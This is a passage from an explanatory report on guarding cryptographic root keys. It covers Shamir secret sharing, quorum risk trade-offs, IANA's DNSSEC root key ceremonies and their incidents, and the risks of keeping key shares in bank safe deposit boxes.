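The three-of-five rule applies only to the backup, so the person who signs releases can act alone and could sign a malicious app. To discourage this, the team set the HSM to record every operation and to stop working if its log fills up. Software copies each entry to an archive that allows additions but no deletions. The HSM does not sign its log, though, and the entries contain little detail, so investigators would also need copies of everything it signed. CalyxOS resumed releases on 2 July 2026, eleven months after the pause began, according to an update to its letter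 to users (CalyxOS, 2025).

### How a secret can be split

CalyxOS used a method of dividing secrets that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, in which a single piece reveals nothing about the secret. Simply cutting a secret into pieces would make it easier to guess. Someone with half of a ten-digit PIN, for example, has only 100,000 possibilities left to try instead of ten billion.

*Shamir's secret sharing* relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while many parabolas pass through any two. The owner chooses a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and gives each person one point on the curve. Any three people can work out the parabola and find the secret number where it crosses the axis.

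Suppose the secret is 11. The owner picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, which gives the curve f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x². All the arithmetic is *modulo 17*, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The five shares are:

| Person (x) | 11 + 3x + 5x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | 37 | 3 |
| 3 | 65 | 14 |
| 4 | 103 | 1 |
| 5 | 151 | 15 |

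The first three people can recover the secret by taking three times the first share, subtracting three times the second and adding the third: 3 × 2 − 3 × 3 + 14 = 11. This works for any parabola because the multipliers 3, −3 and 1 cancel the other terms and leave only the constant. The x term contributes 3 × 1 − 3 × 2 + 3 = 0, and the x² term 3 × 1 − 3 × 4 + 9 = 0. Other groups of three use different multipliers, which depend only on who is in the group.

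Suppose only the first two people meet. From their shares, 2 and 3, they know that the secret equals the third share minus 3, but the third share could be any number from 0 to 16. If it is 14, the secret is 11, and if it is 15, the secret is 12. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one value of the third share, and because the owner chose the curve at random, none fits better than the others. The two people have learned nothing about the secret, and a faster computer would not help them.

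The remainders are essential because with ordinary arithmetic the first share would be 19, and its holder would know that the secret was at most 19. Real software works the same way with much larger numbers, or splits a key one byte at a time.

The scheme's security depends on the program that runs it. If an attacker knew that the program always picked 3 and 5, a single share would be enough to recover the secret: 2 − 3 − 5 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17. The holders couldn't notice the flaw because their shares would look normal, which is a good reason to audit the program beforehand, as CalyxOS did.

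Shamir's scheme also doesn't detect mistakes. If the third person hands over 13 by accident, the calculation gives 10 with no sign of an error. The owner has to test the rebuilt key, for example by decrypting a file with it, preferably before an emergency. Aumasson recommends backups that the owner has tested.

### Shares, smartcards and separate signatures

Shamir's scheme is vulnerable when the owner splits or rebuilds the key, because one computer then holds all of it. An attacker who controls that computer can take the key without stealing any shares. This risk is tolerable for a backup that the owner may never use, but not for a key that has to be rebuilt every time several people approve a signature.

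Monzo keeps the key inside its HSM and divides control over the HSM among between 6 and 12 keyholders, each with a smartcard in a sealed bag and a password that nobody else knows. To sign something, enough of them have to insert their cards and type their passwords behind a screen that hides the keyboard. The bank keeps the required number secret. A compromised laptop never gets the key, but it could submit the wrong file for signature, so a ceremony needs witnesses who check what the HSM signs.

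This arrangement depends on the HSM to enforce the rule. Someone who extracted the key through a flaw in the device, or computed it using ROCA, would not need any of the cards. The HSM can also break, so the owner needs a backup of the key. The managers of the domain name system's root key use smartcards to unlock their HSMs and a separate set of shares for recovery.

A third approach is to give each person a complete key and have devices accept software only if, say, three of five people have signed it. No single computer ever holds enough keys to forge an approval, and each person can check the file on their own equipment. The owner can also buy HSMs from different manufacturers, so that a flaw like ROCA exposes only some of the keys. For large cryptocurrency payments, Distrust requires several signatures from sites that are hours apart, have independent staff and do not rely on one another's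 checks.

The drawback is that the device checking the signatures has to store several public keys and count signatures. A chip designed to check a single signature cannot adopt this rule later if its checking code is in read-only memory. When somebody at the FOSDEM conference asked whether CalyxOS could require two HSMs to approve a release, CalyxOS developers called it an interesting idea they had not yet explored. Cryptographers have also designed ways for several people to produce one ordinary signature together without ever rebuilding the key, and these methods would work with existing chips.

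### Choosing the numbers

Requiring more people to cooperate makes theft harder but accidental loss more likely. Distrust uses "bus factor" for the number of holders an owner can lose while leaving the key usable, and "wrench factor" for the number an attacker would have to threaten. Under a three-of-five rule, the bus factor is two and the wrench factor is three.

Made-up but plausible figures illustrate the effect. Suppose that over the life of a key, each share has a 2% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost, independently of the others. With a three-of-five rule, a thief needs at least three shares. The chance of exactly three thefts is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², where 10 is the number of ways to choose three shares out of five. Adding the much smaller chances of four and five thefts gives about 0.00008, or 1 in 13,000. Recovery fails if at least three shares are lost, and the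 same calculation with 5% puts that chance at about 0.0012, or 1 in 860.

| Rule | Chance that a thief gets enough | Chance that the owner cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| One unsplit copy | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.0012 | 0.0073 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.000008 | 0.14 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.0038 | 0.00003 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.00008 | 0.0012 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.0000008 | 0.023 |

On these figures, a key under three-of-five control is about 260 times less likely to be stolen than a single copy and about 40 times less likely to be lost. Requiring every holder protects very well against theft but makes loss more likely than with a single copy.

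In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul its annual election because decrypting the result required all three trustees and one had lost his key, as Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association could hold another vote, but the owner of a lost root key might have millions of chips that accept no other. According to heise online's *WTF*, the association now requires only two of the three trustees.

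CalyxOS encrypts the shares, so a thief has to steal both a share and the key that decrypts it. Encryption also makes recovery more likely to fail, because a holder who loses either one can't use the share. If a share and its key each have a 5% chance of being lost, the chance that recovery fails rises from 0.0012 to about 0.008.

These figures assume that each share is lost or stolen independently, which is rarely true. Suppose the owner keeps the five shares in three places, with two in the first, two in the second and one in the third. Any two places then hold at least three shares, so a thief needs to break into only two, and two fires would leave the owner with too few shares. Against burglary and fire, the three-of-five scheme now protects the key only as well as a two-of-three scheme would. If the percentages used earlier for each share are applied to each place, theft of the key becomes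 about 15 times as likely and its loss about six times as likely. With only two places, one must hold at least three shares, so a single burglary there is enough to steal the key.

People can be connected as well. Monzo's keyholders all work for Monzo, and CalyxOS gave its shares to its own team members. A manager could pressure all of them, or the company could collapse and its staff scatter. If there were a 1% chance of one event that exposed every share, the overall risk of theft would be about 0.01, or 130 times the figure in the table. Adding more holders from the same company would hardly reduce this risk.

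Distrust recommends choosing holders from different teams and parts of the world. This helps against a local disaster or a corrupt department, but the holders would still have the same employer. To remove that connection, a company would have to entrust outsiders with enough shares that its own staff could not rebuild the key alone. It would then need the outsiders' cooperation to recover its own key.

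## A complete ceremony: the root key of the domain name system

Outside volunteers have shared control of the root key of the domain name system (DNS) since 2010. The DNS is the directory that turns names such as example.org into network addresses, and the root key lets computers detect forged entries in it. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, holds the key through a department called IANA. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that the company Verisign signs the entries at the top of the directory with an intermediate key, which it replaces every three months. IANA signs each intermediate key with the root key, officially called the *key signing key* (KSK).

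The domain name system's root key is the best public example of a root key in physical custody, though it does not protect AI hardware. IANA publishes the scripts, recordings and logs of its key ceremonies, and its *DNSSEC Information* page also offers independent audit reports. AI hardware makers publish only summaries of how they look after their root keys.

### Two sites and seven tiers

IANA has one facility in Culpeper, Virginia, and another in El Segundo, California. It holds a ceremony about every three months, alternating between the two sites. Each has all the equipment and data needed to use the key, so IANA could still sign after a fire at one of them.

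IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides each site into seven tiers. The first three are the areas between the street and the ceremony room, which is tier 4. Tier 5 is the safe room, a metal cage inside the ceremony room. Tier 6 is the two safes in the cage, and tier 7 is the equipment and safe deposit boxes inside them.

To guard against a lone insider, no one may be alone in the two inner rooms. An authorised person can enter only with a second one, and both must stay until they leave together. Other controls guard against burglars. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025), the alarm company treats any visit that IANA has not announced, or any lost connection to the monitoring system, as an intrusion, so cutting the line brings guards. The doors stay locked in a power failure. Metal keys exist for emergencies, but IANA's *Root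 Zone KSK Operator Physical Access Control Procedure* (2025) requires that using one always sets off an alarm.

*DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021), a walk-through by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, lists what is in the safes. The equipment safe holds the HSMs, two laptops for operating them, the laptops' operating system on a DVD, and an encrypted backup of the root key. The credentials safe holds the smartcards that activate the HSMs. A burglar who emptied only the equipment safe could not use the HSMs without the smartcards, and the HSMs erase the key if they detect tampering.

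The smartcards are in safe deposit boxes mounted inside the credentials safe. Each box needs two metal keys. IANA's ceremony administrator has a *guard key* that works with every box, and a volunteer called a *crypto officer* has the other key to one box. The administrator therefore can't take a card unnoticed between ceremonies, and a crypto officer can't enter the building alone.

### Who can open what

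The procedure distributes access so that each person depends on several others:

| Role | Number of people | What they hold | What they still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator (staff) | At least 2 per site | Entry card and guard key | A witness to enter the inner rooms, and someone to open the safes |
| Internal witness (staff) | At least 2 per site | Entry card | An administrator to enter the safe room |
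| Equipment safe controller (staff) | 2 per site | Combination to that safe | An administrator and a witness as escorts |
| Credentials safe controller (staff) | 2 per site | Combination to that safe | An administrator and a witness as escorts |
| Crypto officer (volunteer) | 7 per site | Key to one box | An escort, an open safe and the guard key |
| Recovery key share holder (volunteer) | 7 in total | One share of the key that decrypts backups | Four more shares and a backup |

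Nobody may know the combinations to both safes or be a controller at both sites. IANA changes the combination whenever it replaces a controller, because the former controller still knows the old one.

The volunteers come from the technical community and must not be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. Because no contract obliges them to attend, ICANN cannot order them to, but it would also find them harder to pressure than employees. In *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, IANA asks them to keep their travel documents valid for an emergency ceremony, which would probably take place within 48 to 72 hours of the announcement.

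### Three to sign and five to recover

An HSM needs cards from three of the site's seven crypto officers before it will sign. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN of every smartcard to 11223344. Publishing the PIN means nobody can forget it, but the protection then has to come from the boxes that hold the cards and from requiring three cards.

The ceremony needs at least three of the seven officers. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, the organisers try to have at least four present in case one cannot take part. If each officer had a 5% chance of dropping out, inviting four instead of three would cut the chance of a failed ceremony from about 14% to 1.4%.

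The other quorum is for disasters in which all the HSMs fail and IANA has to restore the root key from its encrypted backup. The *storage master key* that decrypts the backup also exists as seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. Seven other volunteers keep these on smartcards away from both facilities, in bank safe deposit boxes or similar places. Recovering the root key takes both five shares and the backup, which is kept in the equipment safe, so neither five dishonest shareholders nor a burglar who stole the backup could do it alone.

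Recovery requires five shares, so losing three would make it impossible. IANA can probably accept this risk because the working HSMs also contain the storage key. If shares went missing, IANA could use an HSM to issue a new set before they were needed for recovery. It has to learn of losses in time to do this, so each shareholder proves every year that they still have their card and brings it to a ceremony every five years for testing or replacement.

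IANA has since installed a newer make of HSM for the root key scheduled to take over in October 2026. These devices protect their backups differently, but the policy still requires both quorums.

### Preparing the file

A month or two before the ceremony, Verisign sends IANA a *key signing request*, a file containing the public keys it wants IANA to sign for the next quarter. The request divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days. IANA will make a separate signature for each slot, valid for 21 days, so that consecutive signatures overlap.

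IANA hashes the file and checks the hash with Verisign through another channel, such as a phone call. Someone who replaced the file on its way to IANA would also have to interfere with that channel.

Anyone can read the draft script in advance and watch the ceremony online. IANA also admits a few members of the public, who show government identification and, where possible, have their bags checked at reception.

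### Opening the safes

In the simplest ceremonies, the only task is to sign Verisign's keys. After the cameras start, the ceremony administrator, the internal witness, the controller of the credentials safe and the crypto officers go into the safe room. A second administrator and a second witness stay in the ceremony room, so that nobody is alone in either room.

The controller opens the credentials safe. Each officer then opens a box together with the administrator and takes out a smartcard in a sealed bag. They check the bag for damage and compare its serial number with the record from the last ceremony. Each box also contains a second card for more advanced operations. They check that card's bag as well but leave it in the box. The controller locks the safe, and everyone leaves the cage.

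The access system makes the administrator and witness wait briefly before they can go back in, this time with the controller of the equipment safe. They take out an HSM, a laptop and the DVD. They check the bags around these items and around everything they leave in the safe, since checking the remaining bags could reveal that someone had opened the spare HSM. Then they lock this safe too.

The group never has both safes open at once, and a controller would need a colleague's help to steal both an HSM and the cards that operate it. The group brings the HSM and cards together only on a table in the ceremony room, in front of the cameras, the volunteers, an outside auditor and a representative of Verisign.

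### Starting the laptop and the HSM

The laptop has no battery, hard drive, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The administrator starts it from the DVD and connects it to a printer and a screen that everyone can see. The participants check the hash of the DVD. The administrator sets the clock by hand because the laptop cannot keep time while unplugged.

These steps stop malicious software from surviving on the laptop from one ceremony to the next. IANA publishes the operating system, so outsiders can look for flaws in it. But the laptop itself displays the hash of its DVD, so a laptop with altered hardware could display a false value.

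The administrator connects the HSM to the laptop with two cables, one for data and one for the HSM's log. Three crypto officers hand over their cards, and the administrator inserts them one after another. The HSM is now ready to sign, and at least three officers must stay in the room while it is active. An employee who got hold of an HSM without the cards could not activate it.

A malicious laptop couldn't copy the root key, but it could request an extra signature from the HSM. The HSM's log should record this, although the log also passes through the laptop, which might alter it. The attacker would then have to get the signature out of a room with no network, most likely on one of the USB sticks the administrator uses to carry files. Several people receive copies of the sticks' contents. These obstacles make the attack difficult, though not impossible for someone who had tampered with the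 laptop and could later get hold of a stick.

### Confirming the request

The administrator plugs in a USB stick with Verisign's request. The signing program checks that Verisign has the private half of each key in the file and that the request follows on from the previous one. It then displays the dates, the key numbers and the file's hash.

The program also displays the hash as 32 ordinary words, which are easier to compare by ear than 64 letters and digits. One hash from 2022 began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". Verisign's representative proves their identity and that they still work for the company, then reads the words aloud from Verisign's own copy while the others follow along on the screen. If everything matches and nobody objects, the administrator types "y" and the HSM signs.

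This check protects against someone at IANA, or anyone with access to the USB stick, substituting a request that contains their own key. The representative has to bring the words from outside, because reading them from the screen would prove nothing. The check doesn't help if an intruder has already altered the request at Verisign, because both sides would then have the same malicious file and the words would match.

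The administrator saves the signatures on the stick, makes a backup and prints a log for everyone in the room. IANA usually sends the signatures to Verisign the next day. Verisign checks them before use, so it would notice if the laptop had signed other keys instead of the real ones.

### Packing up and publishing the records

The three officers present their cards again to deactivate the HSM. The administrator seals it in a new bag, and the witness records the serial number. They make five copies of the logs for auditing, shut down the laptop, and bag it and the other equipment. They return the HSM, the laptop and the DVD to the equipment safe. Then they open the credentials safe and return the smartcards, also in new bags, to their boxes.

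Throughout the ceremony, the witness writes down the time of each step and any departure from the script. All the participants sign the witness's copy to confirm that it is accurate, and the cameras stop only after they have signed. The auditors also receive the records of who went through which door.

Filip, a crypto officer, reports that a 2022 ceremony involved 14 people and took six hours. Small departures from the script are common. Another crypto officer wrote for LACNIC (2025), the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that the April 2025 ceremony was the first without a departure since he took on the role two years earlier.

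IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) is the public record of the ceremony held in El Segundo on 12 August 2026. It includes the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras, the laptop's operating system with its hash, the logs from the laptop and the HSM, and a certificate for the destruction of two retired HSMs. A viewer can compare the video with the script to see whether the administrator skipped a step, but has to rely on certification and the auditors for what happens inside the HSM.

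### What a tamper-evident bag can reveal

A *tamper-evident bag* has a serial number and a seal that shows visible damage if someone opens it. Anyone can cut one open, so its purpose is to make sure the owner finds out. An intruder could put the contents in a new bag, but its number would not match the one in the signed script and on video. A dishonest employee who changed IANA's copy of those records could not change the copies that other people had downloaded.

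IANA also uses the bags to check new HSMs. When one arrives, staff compare its serial number and the number on its bag with details the manufacturer sent separately. This would reveal if someone had swapped the device during delivery, unless they had also intercepted the manufacturer's message.

The sealed bags are most useful when IANA's couriers use them to carry encrypted copies of a new root key to the other site. If IANA loses track of a package, it must treat the key as compromised and may not put it into service. Nothing depends on the new key yet, so detecting a theft at this stage is as good as preventing it.

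For a key already in use, the bags may reveal a theft only months later. Each site normally holds a ceremony every six months, and if an officer misses one, their box could stay closed for longer. In the meantime, IANA relies on its alarms and entry records. The seals are also imperfect. The procedure recommends replacing a shareholder's bag if that type has "known vulnerabilities", which presumably means someone has learned to open it without leaving a mark.

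### What colluding staff could do

The crypto officers' keys do not give them a veto, because IANA can drill their boxes open, as it does when an officer is unavailable or has lost a key. On paper, about five employees could therefore sign whatever they liked without any crypto officer. An administrator, a witness and one controller for each safe could get an HSM and three cards, and the PIN is public. To avoid an alarm, they would also need someone to tell the alarm company about the visit.

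But they could hardly do so in secret, because they would leave broken locks, opened bags, an entry record and possibly video of the rooms, which IANA is supposed to keep for at least six months. The policy describes "undetected theft, tampering, or unauthorized use" as completely unacceptable, and the volunteers mainly make such acts easier to detect. If the volunteers did not hold the metal keys to the boxes, the same employees could open the boxes, use the cards and put them back, and only the bags and records would show what they had done.

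The volunteers have much less power to misuse the root key. A crypto officer takes home only the key to a box. Even all seven officers at a site, acting together, could not sign anything unless staff let them in and opened the safes.

### The safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before Ceremony 40 in El Segundo, IANA was replacing the locks on both safes. Neither the controller of the equipment safe, which held the HSMs for the ceremony, nor the backup controller could open it, because the lock accepted the combination without releasing the bolt.

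IANA postponed the ceremony and told the public that the safe's contents were not in danger. Davies (2020) pointed out in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* that IANA had a complete replica of the facility in Virginia, and it could have moved the ceremony there. After discussing the options with the volunteers, IANA decided to repair the safe.

A locksmith started drilling on Friday 14 February. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a first-hand account, describes drilling as the manufacturer's own method for this kind of fault. Opening the safe was supposed to take a few hours but took almost 20 hours of work over two days. Staff then checked that the drilling had not triggered the HSMs' tamper sensors, which could have erased the key. The ceremony took place on Saturday evening.

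The DNS kept working throughout because the ceremony was meant to produce signatures that Verisign would not need until April. IANA had several weeks to spare and a second site, so it was never close to losing the key.

The episode also suggests how long a burglary would take. A professional with the right tools, the manufacturer's instructions and no fear of the police needed most of a day to get into one safe. A burglar would need to open both safes, and the alarms only have to bring someone before the drilling is finished. But the safe delayed IANA, its rightful owner, just as effectively as it would delay a burglar.

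### Signing without the volunteers in the room

The next ceremony was due in April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most international travel. IANA's volunteers live in different parts of the world, and hardly any could reach either site. This time there was also a deadline, because without new signatures the checks on DNS entries would start to fail in July (Domain Incite, 2020).

In March, the most likely plan seemed to be for Californian staff, perhaps with a locksmith, to force the boxes open while everyone else watched remotely (InfoQ, 2020). But after the trouble with the safe in February, IANA preferred to avoid more drilling (The Register, 2020). Instead, four crypto officers sent IANA their box keys in tamper-evident bags. IANA moved the ceremony from Virginia to El Segundo so that its staff would not have to fly. On 23 April, staff used the keys on the officers' behalf, with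 each officer watching by video and giving permission. The staff then sealed the keys in new bags and sent them back.

For a few days, IANA's own staff had everything they needed to sign without breaking a lock. The separation between staff and volunteers depended on the bags, the video link and the honesty of the people in the room. The volunteers could still have raised the alarm if they had seen something wrong, but they could not have withheld their cards.

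IANA also made enough signatures for nine months instead of three, so that it would not need another ceremony until early 2021. This created a new risk, because a thief who stole one of Verisign's keys could use it for as long as they also had valid root signatures for it. IANA therefore kept the extra signatures and released them to Verisign at roughly the times it would normally have made them. It did the same in February 2021.

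IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) now includes these improvised measures. If the crypto officers cannot attend, IANA reschedules if there is time. Otherwise it asks them to send their box keys, and if that fails, it drills the boxes open. It must film the event in either case. If both facilities are out of reach, IANA creates a temporary root key in an HSM elsewhere and publishes the public half. DNS server operators would then have to install the new key, and APNIC's 2021 walk-through warns that some might have to turn off signature checks temporarily.

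A chip maker would have more time in an emergency, because the firmware on its chips does not stop working after three weeks without a fresh signature. However, if the chip maker uses its root key only once every few years, it might not notice a jammed lock or a dead smartcard until it needs the key. It would also have no equivalent of IANA's temporary key if its chips identify the root key by a hash in their fuses and have no spare.

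## Bank safe deposit boxes and other places to store the pieces

IANA always keeps the domain name system's root key in its own custody, but it gives seven outsiders the shares that decrypt the backups. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* calls a safe deposit box at the holder's local bank "a good choice" for storing a share. This is the best-documented case of bank boxes helping to protect a root key. No AI hardware maker is known to have said that it keeps a root key, or part of one, in a bank, although a company could do so without announcing it.

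A bank safe deposit box is useful mainly because it keeps one piece of a secret in a building that the key's owner does not run, in a vault that the owner's staff cannot enter at will. It is a poor place for anything that can be used without the other pieces, because burglars, police and bank employees have all opened boxes without the customer's permission.

### How a bank box works

The University of Washington's *(un)-Safe Deposit Box Security Review*, written for a security course, describes how safe deposit boxes usually work. A customer who rents a box shows identification, gives the bank a sample signature and receives a key. Each box has two locks, one for the customer's key and one for the bank's. On later visits, staff typically check the customer's identity and signature, record the visit, and go into the vault to open the second lock. If the customer loses the key, the bank has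 a locksmith drill the box.

The reviewer, who had rented such boxes, was surprised at "how stunningly insecure they are", but acknowledged that banks may have controls that customers don't see. Still, a box protects a share of a root key from remote intruders because it has no network connection. The holder also gets a vault, an identity check and a record of visits without having to build them.

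The box can also be outside the employer's control, but only if the holder rents it personally. A manager can order staff to open the office safe but has no authority over an employee's own box. If the company rents all the boxes in its own name, whoever controls its dealings with the bank could probably add a new signatory to every one, so five vaults would give little more protection against a dishonest executive than one.

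### What to put in it

The contents of a bank box should be useless on their own. A single share meets that test, as does an encrypted backup whose decryption key is elsewhere, or a smartcard that unlocks an HSM kept in another place. CCAT's root HSM would fail because it is in the same envelope as its PINs.

IANA's key management policy is stricter still. It forbids staff to take any device containing an active root key out of the secure facilities "at any time in any form", which rules out putting even an encrypted backup in a bank. The cards that hold key shares can travel much more freely. IANA tells holders they can carry them through airport X-ray machines, and it expects no general export restrictions because each card contains only a fragment of a key.

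Shares and backups merit different treatment. If a share disappears, the owner can create a new decryption key, make new backups with it and destroy the old ones. The missing share is then useless. But if a thief has copied an encrypted backup, the owner can't destroy that copy, so the old shares remain dangerous for as long as devices trust the root key.

But Kim Davies, the head of IANA, pointed out at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) that the backups are in the same buildings as the HSMs. Few disasters would disable every HSM at both sites and leave a backup intact, so he questioned whether the recovery shares were useful at all. He raised the possibility of moving the backups elsewhere or opening a third facility, which would also give attackers another target. A chip maker with only one secure site would have a stronger case for putting an encrypted backup in a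 distant bank, as long as the shares that decrypt it were kept somewhere else.

On an ICANN mailing list (2018), one participant proposed a way to make the shares easy to replace. The operator would encrypt each share to a different smartcard, then print the encrypted shares and distribute them widely. Only the cards would need protection. No holder would receive the card for their own share, and two people would jointly control each card, for example by keeping it in a safe deposit box that requires both their signatures.

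### Who keeps key material in a bank

IANA lets the recovery share holders choose exactly where to keep their shares. At least three of the original seven used a bank or a safe deposit box.

One cardholder was Ondřej Surý, who worked for the Czech internet registry. In *Strážce klíče* (2010), an interview with the Czech magazine Víkend HN, he said he had picked a bank with boxes available and kept his card there, but he would not name the bank. Although he represented the registry, he alone was responsible for protecting the card. The British holder, Paul Kane, also put his card in a safety deposit box, according to TechRadar's *Brit gets key to internet's DNS servers*. The third was the American security researcher Dan Kaminsky, whose death led to a long search for his box.

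Surý thought the volunteers were there mainly to show that ICANN was open to the rest of the world, and that security would have been essentially the same if ICANN had locked everything important in its own safe. He was probably right about burglary. But ICANN's staff already have the encrypted backups. If they also had the shares, a few of them could restore the root key to their own HSM and use it without returning to the ceremony room. Keeping the shares with outsiders makes that much harder.

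Certificate authorities, the companies that issue certificates to websites, have to publish how they protect their keys. Entrust's *Private Key Protection* requires the company to protect every copy of a private key the same way as the original, to keep its HSMs in secure facilities and to have at least two people activate a key. An ordinary bank box that one employee could open would probably not meet those rules. No well-known certificate authority appears to name a bank vault in its published rules.

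Bank boxes are recommended more often in bitcoin custody, where an individual may have no secure building. The *Operational Security Guide* (2022) from Unchained, a company that helps customers look after their own bitcoin, gives advice for people who hold two keys. Each key is on a small device and has a *recovery seed*, a list of words that can recreate it. The guide recommends keeping the two devices and two seeds in four separate places. It accepts several boxes at one bank as a less than ideal alternative, but advises against keeping both seeds at the same bank.

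A recovery seed is a complete key. If one key were enough to spend the money, storing a seed in a deposit box would break the rule that a box's contents should not be usable on their own, but Unchained's standard arrangement requires two keys. If the seeds are kept at two banks, one dishonest employee, or a court order addressed to one bank, can reach only one seed.

Distrust's *share recovery* sets similar conditions for company keys. Each share must be stored in a separate geographic location that only a fixed list of people may enter. Distrust's examples are a safety deposit box and a safe rated TL-15 or better. A TL-15 rating means the safe's door withstood 15 minutes of attack with common tools, so the safe still needs an alarm and someone nearby to respond to it.

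### The search for Dan Kaminsky's card

Kaminsky discovered a weakness in the DNS that helped persuade its operators to adopt digital signatures. He received his recovery card at the first ceremony in 2010 and confirmed every year that it was safe. IANA never needed the card. When he died in April 2021, IANA had no emergency contact for him and did not know where the card was.

Davies told the story at the ICANN workshop that October. IANA waited a few weeks, then found Kaminsky's relatives because they had spoken to the press. The relatives referred IANA to a lawyer, who eventually put it in touch with Kaminsky's parents. His parents knew about his role and wanted to help, but he had followed the rules and kept the card's location secret from them too. The card was not in his home. He had been living in San Francisco, but the family worked out that the card was probably in a bank in New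 York. They did not know which bank or branch.

Settling his estate took months. Even after the family identified the likely branch, the estate struggled to get access to the box. The family eventually flew to New York, where the bank drilled the box open and they found the card inside. Davies met them in San Francisco the day after they returned, and a day later he took the card to a safe in ICANN's Los Angeles office. The tamper-evident bag from 2010 was intact, so IANA was confident that nobody had touched the card in 11 years.

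IANA could have recovered the root key without Kaminsky. Davies said that recovery needed four of the seven shares, but IANA's written policy says five, which would have left only one of the remaining six to spare. Replacing the whole set would have required all the holders to travel to a ceremony, which was impractical during the pandemic. IANA therefore kept looking for the card.

The bank kept everyone else out, as Kaminsky presumably wanted. If an employee holding a share died, their company would face the same problem, since it would have no automatic right to a box the employee had rented. It could ask each holder to register a second person with the bank, but that person could then also take the share.

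Steve Crocker, an internet pioneer who was at the workshop, suggested another solution, in which each holder writes down where the card is and encrypts the note so that several people must cooperate to decrypt it. IANA now makes holders responsible for providing and maintaining records of where they store their shares, and recommends that they name an emergency contact. In September 2021 it added instructions for when a holder is unavailable, including that staff should treat a recovered share as compromised if they cannot rule out tampering.

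The yearly check has changed little. IANA sends each holder a secret phrase and asks for a photograph of the share next to it, which requires a trip to the bank each year. The phrase shows that the photograph is recent, much as a nonce does for an attestation report. A photograph cannot show that a card still works, and in 2021 Davies said IANA had not seen the holders in person since 2010. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) lists replacing two holders and reissuing recovery credentials among that ceremony's objectives.

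### The Gelsenkirchen burglary

In December 2025, thieves drilled from a parking garage into the vault of a savings bank in Gelsenkirchen, in western Germany. They broke into about 3,000 safe deposit boxes, more than 95% of those at the branch, affecting about 2,700 customers, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). The German broadcaster DW reported that police initially estimated losses at around €30 million, based on an average insured value of about €10,000 per box. Because it relies on insured values, the estimate is weak evidence of what customers actually kept there.

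DW reported that the branch's computer system logged the first box opening at 10:45 on Saturday 27 December and the last at 14:44. If the thieves opened all 3,100 or so boxes in that time, they averaged about 13 a minute. Police would not say whether they had, and the system may have stopped recording before the thieves finished. The burglary was discovered only on Monday, after a fire alarm.

The bank had a record of the break-in for almost two days before anyone acted on it. IANA is better protected against such a delay because its alarm company treats an unannounced visit as an intrusion. The locksmith who opened IANA's jammed safe needed almost 20 hours to get through one door. In Gelsenkirchen the thieves went through the wall, and the individual boxes behind it evidently did little to stop them.

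A burglary like this would probably not expose a root key if the vault held only one share. Thieves looking for gold have no use for a smartcard in a sealed bag and might throw it away. The owner would still have to treat the share as both compromised and lost, and issue a new set.

A large burglary makes the news, but someone looking for a particular share would more likely try to open a few boxes quietly. *Germany* (Connor and Berry, 2026) reported that thieves had emptied four boxes in broad daylight at another savings bank in the same state, the third such case there in a matter of days. *Burglars ransack safe-deposit boxes in German bank heist* (Inayatullah, 2026) reported that burglars broke into 14 boxes at a bank in the northern town of Stuhr in February. Neither case involved a known attempt to steal a cryptographic key.

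### The raid on US Private Vaults

A government can open a vault without breaking in. In March 2021 the FBI raided US Private Vaults, a non-bank safe deposit box company in Beverly Hills. Agents opened about 700 customers' boxes and made what they called an inventory of the contents. The government then tried to confiscate gold, silver, jewellery and $86 million in cash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court finds FBI did violate rights* (2024).

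Customers sued, and in January 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Snitko v. United States* (2024) that the FBI had violated their constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The court sent the case back so that the FBI would sequester or destroy its records of the search that related to those customers. The government did not appeal, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), which represented the customers.

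Under the ruling, police can still open a bank box if they have a valid warrant for that particular box. One of the three judges wrote separately that the government should never be allowed to inventory a locked box without a warrant to examine its contents, but the other two did not join that opinion.

An agent who photographs a key share printed on paper has a perfect copy of it, while a photograph of a smartcard in a sealed bag reveals nothing about the secret inside. The court's order came almost three years after the search, and even then nobody could prove to a key's owner that every copy of a photographed share was gone, so the owner would have to replace the shares.

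Property can also disappear during a seizure. According to the Institute for Justice, the FBI failed to return 63 gold coins, worth more than $166,000, to a customer named Don Mellein. The government at first claimed immunity but later agreed to compensate him in full. A key's owner cannot buy a replacement for a lost share and would have to rely on the holders of the other shares.

Spreading shares across countries makes it harder for one government to seize them all. Surý, Kane and Kaminsky were in the Czech Republic, Britain and the United States, so a government that wanted all three cards would probably have needed help from the other two governments. A chip maker whose holders all live in one country does not get this protection, even if they use different banks.

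### Mistakes by the bank

Banks rely on their records to decide who may open a box, and those records can be wrong. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated a case in which a customer could not open box 21, which the signature card wrongly listed as hers. Staff assumed her key was faulty and called a locksmith, who began to drill before anyone noticed that the box belonged to other people. Employees then emptied it into a tamper-proof bag, which they sealed, stamped and signed. The owners later reported that their wedding video was missing.

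The bank's bag could reveal only tampering that occurred after staff sealed it. A holder who had already sealed a share in their own numbered bag could also detect tampering before that point.

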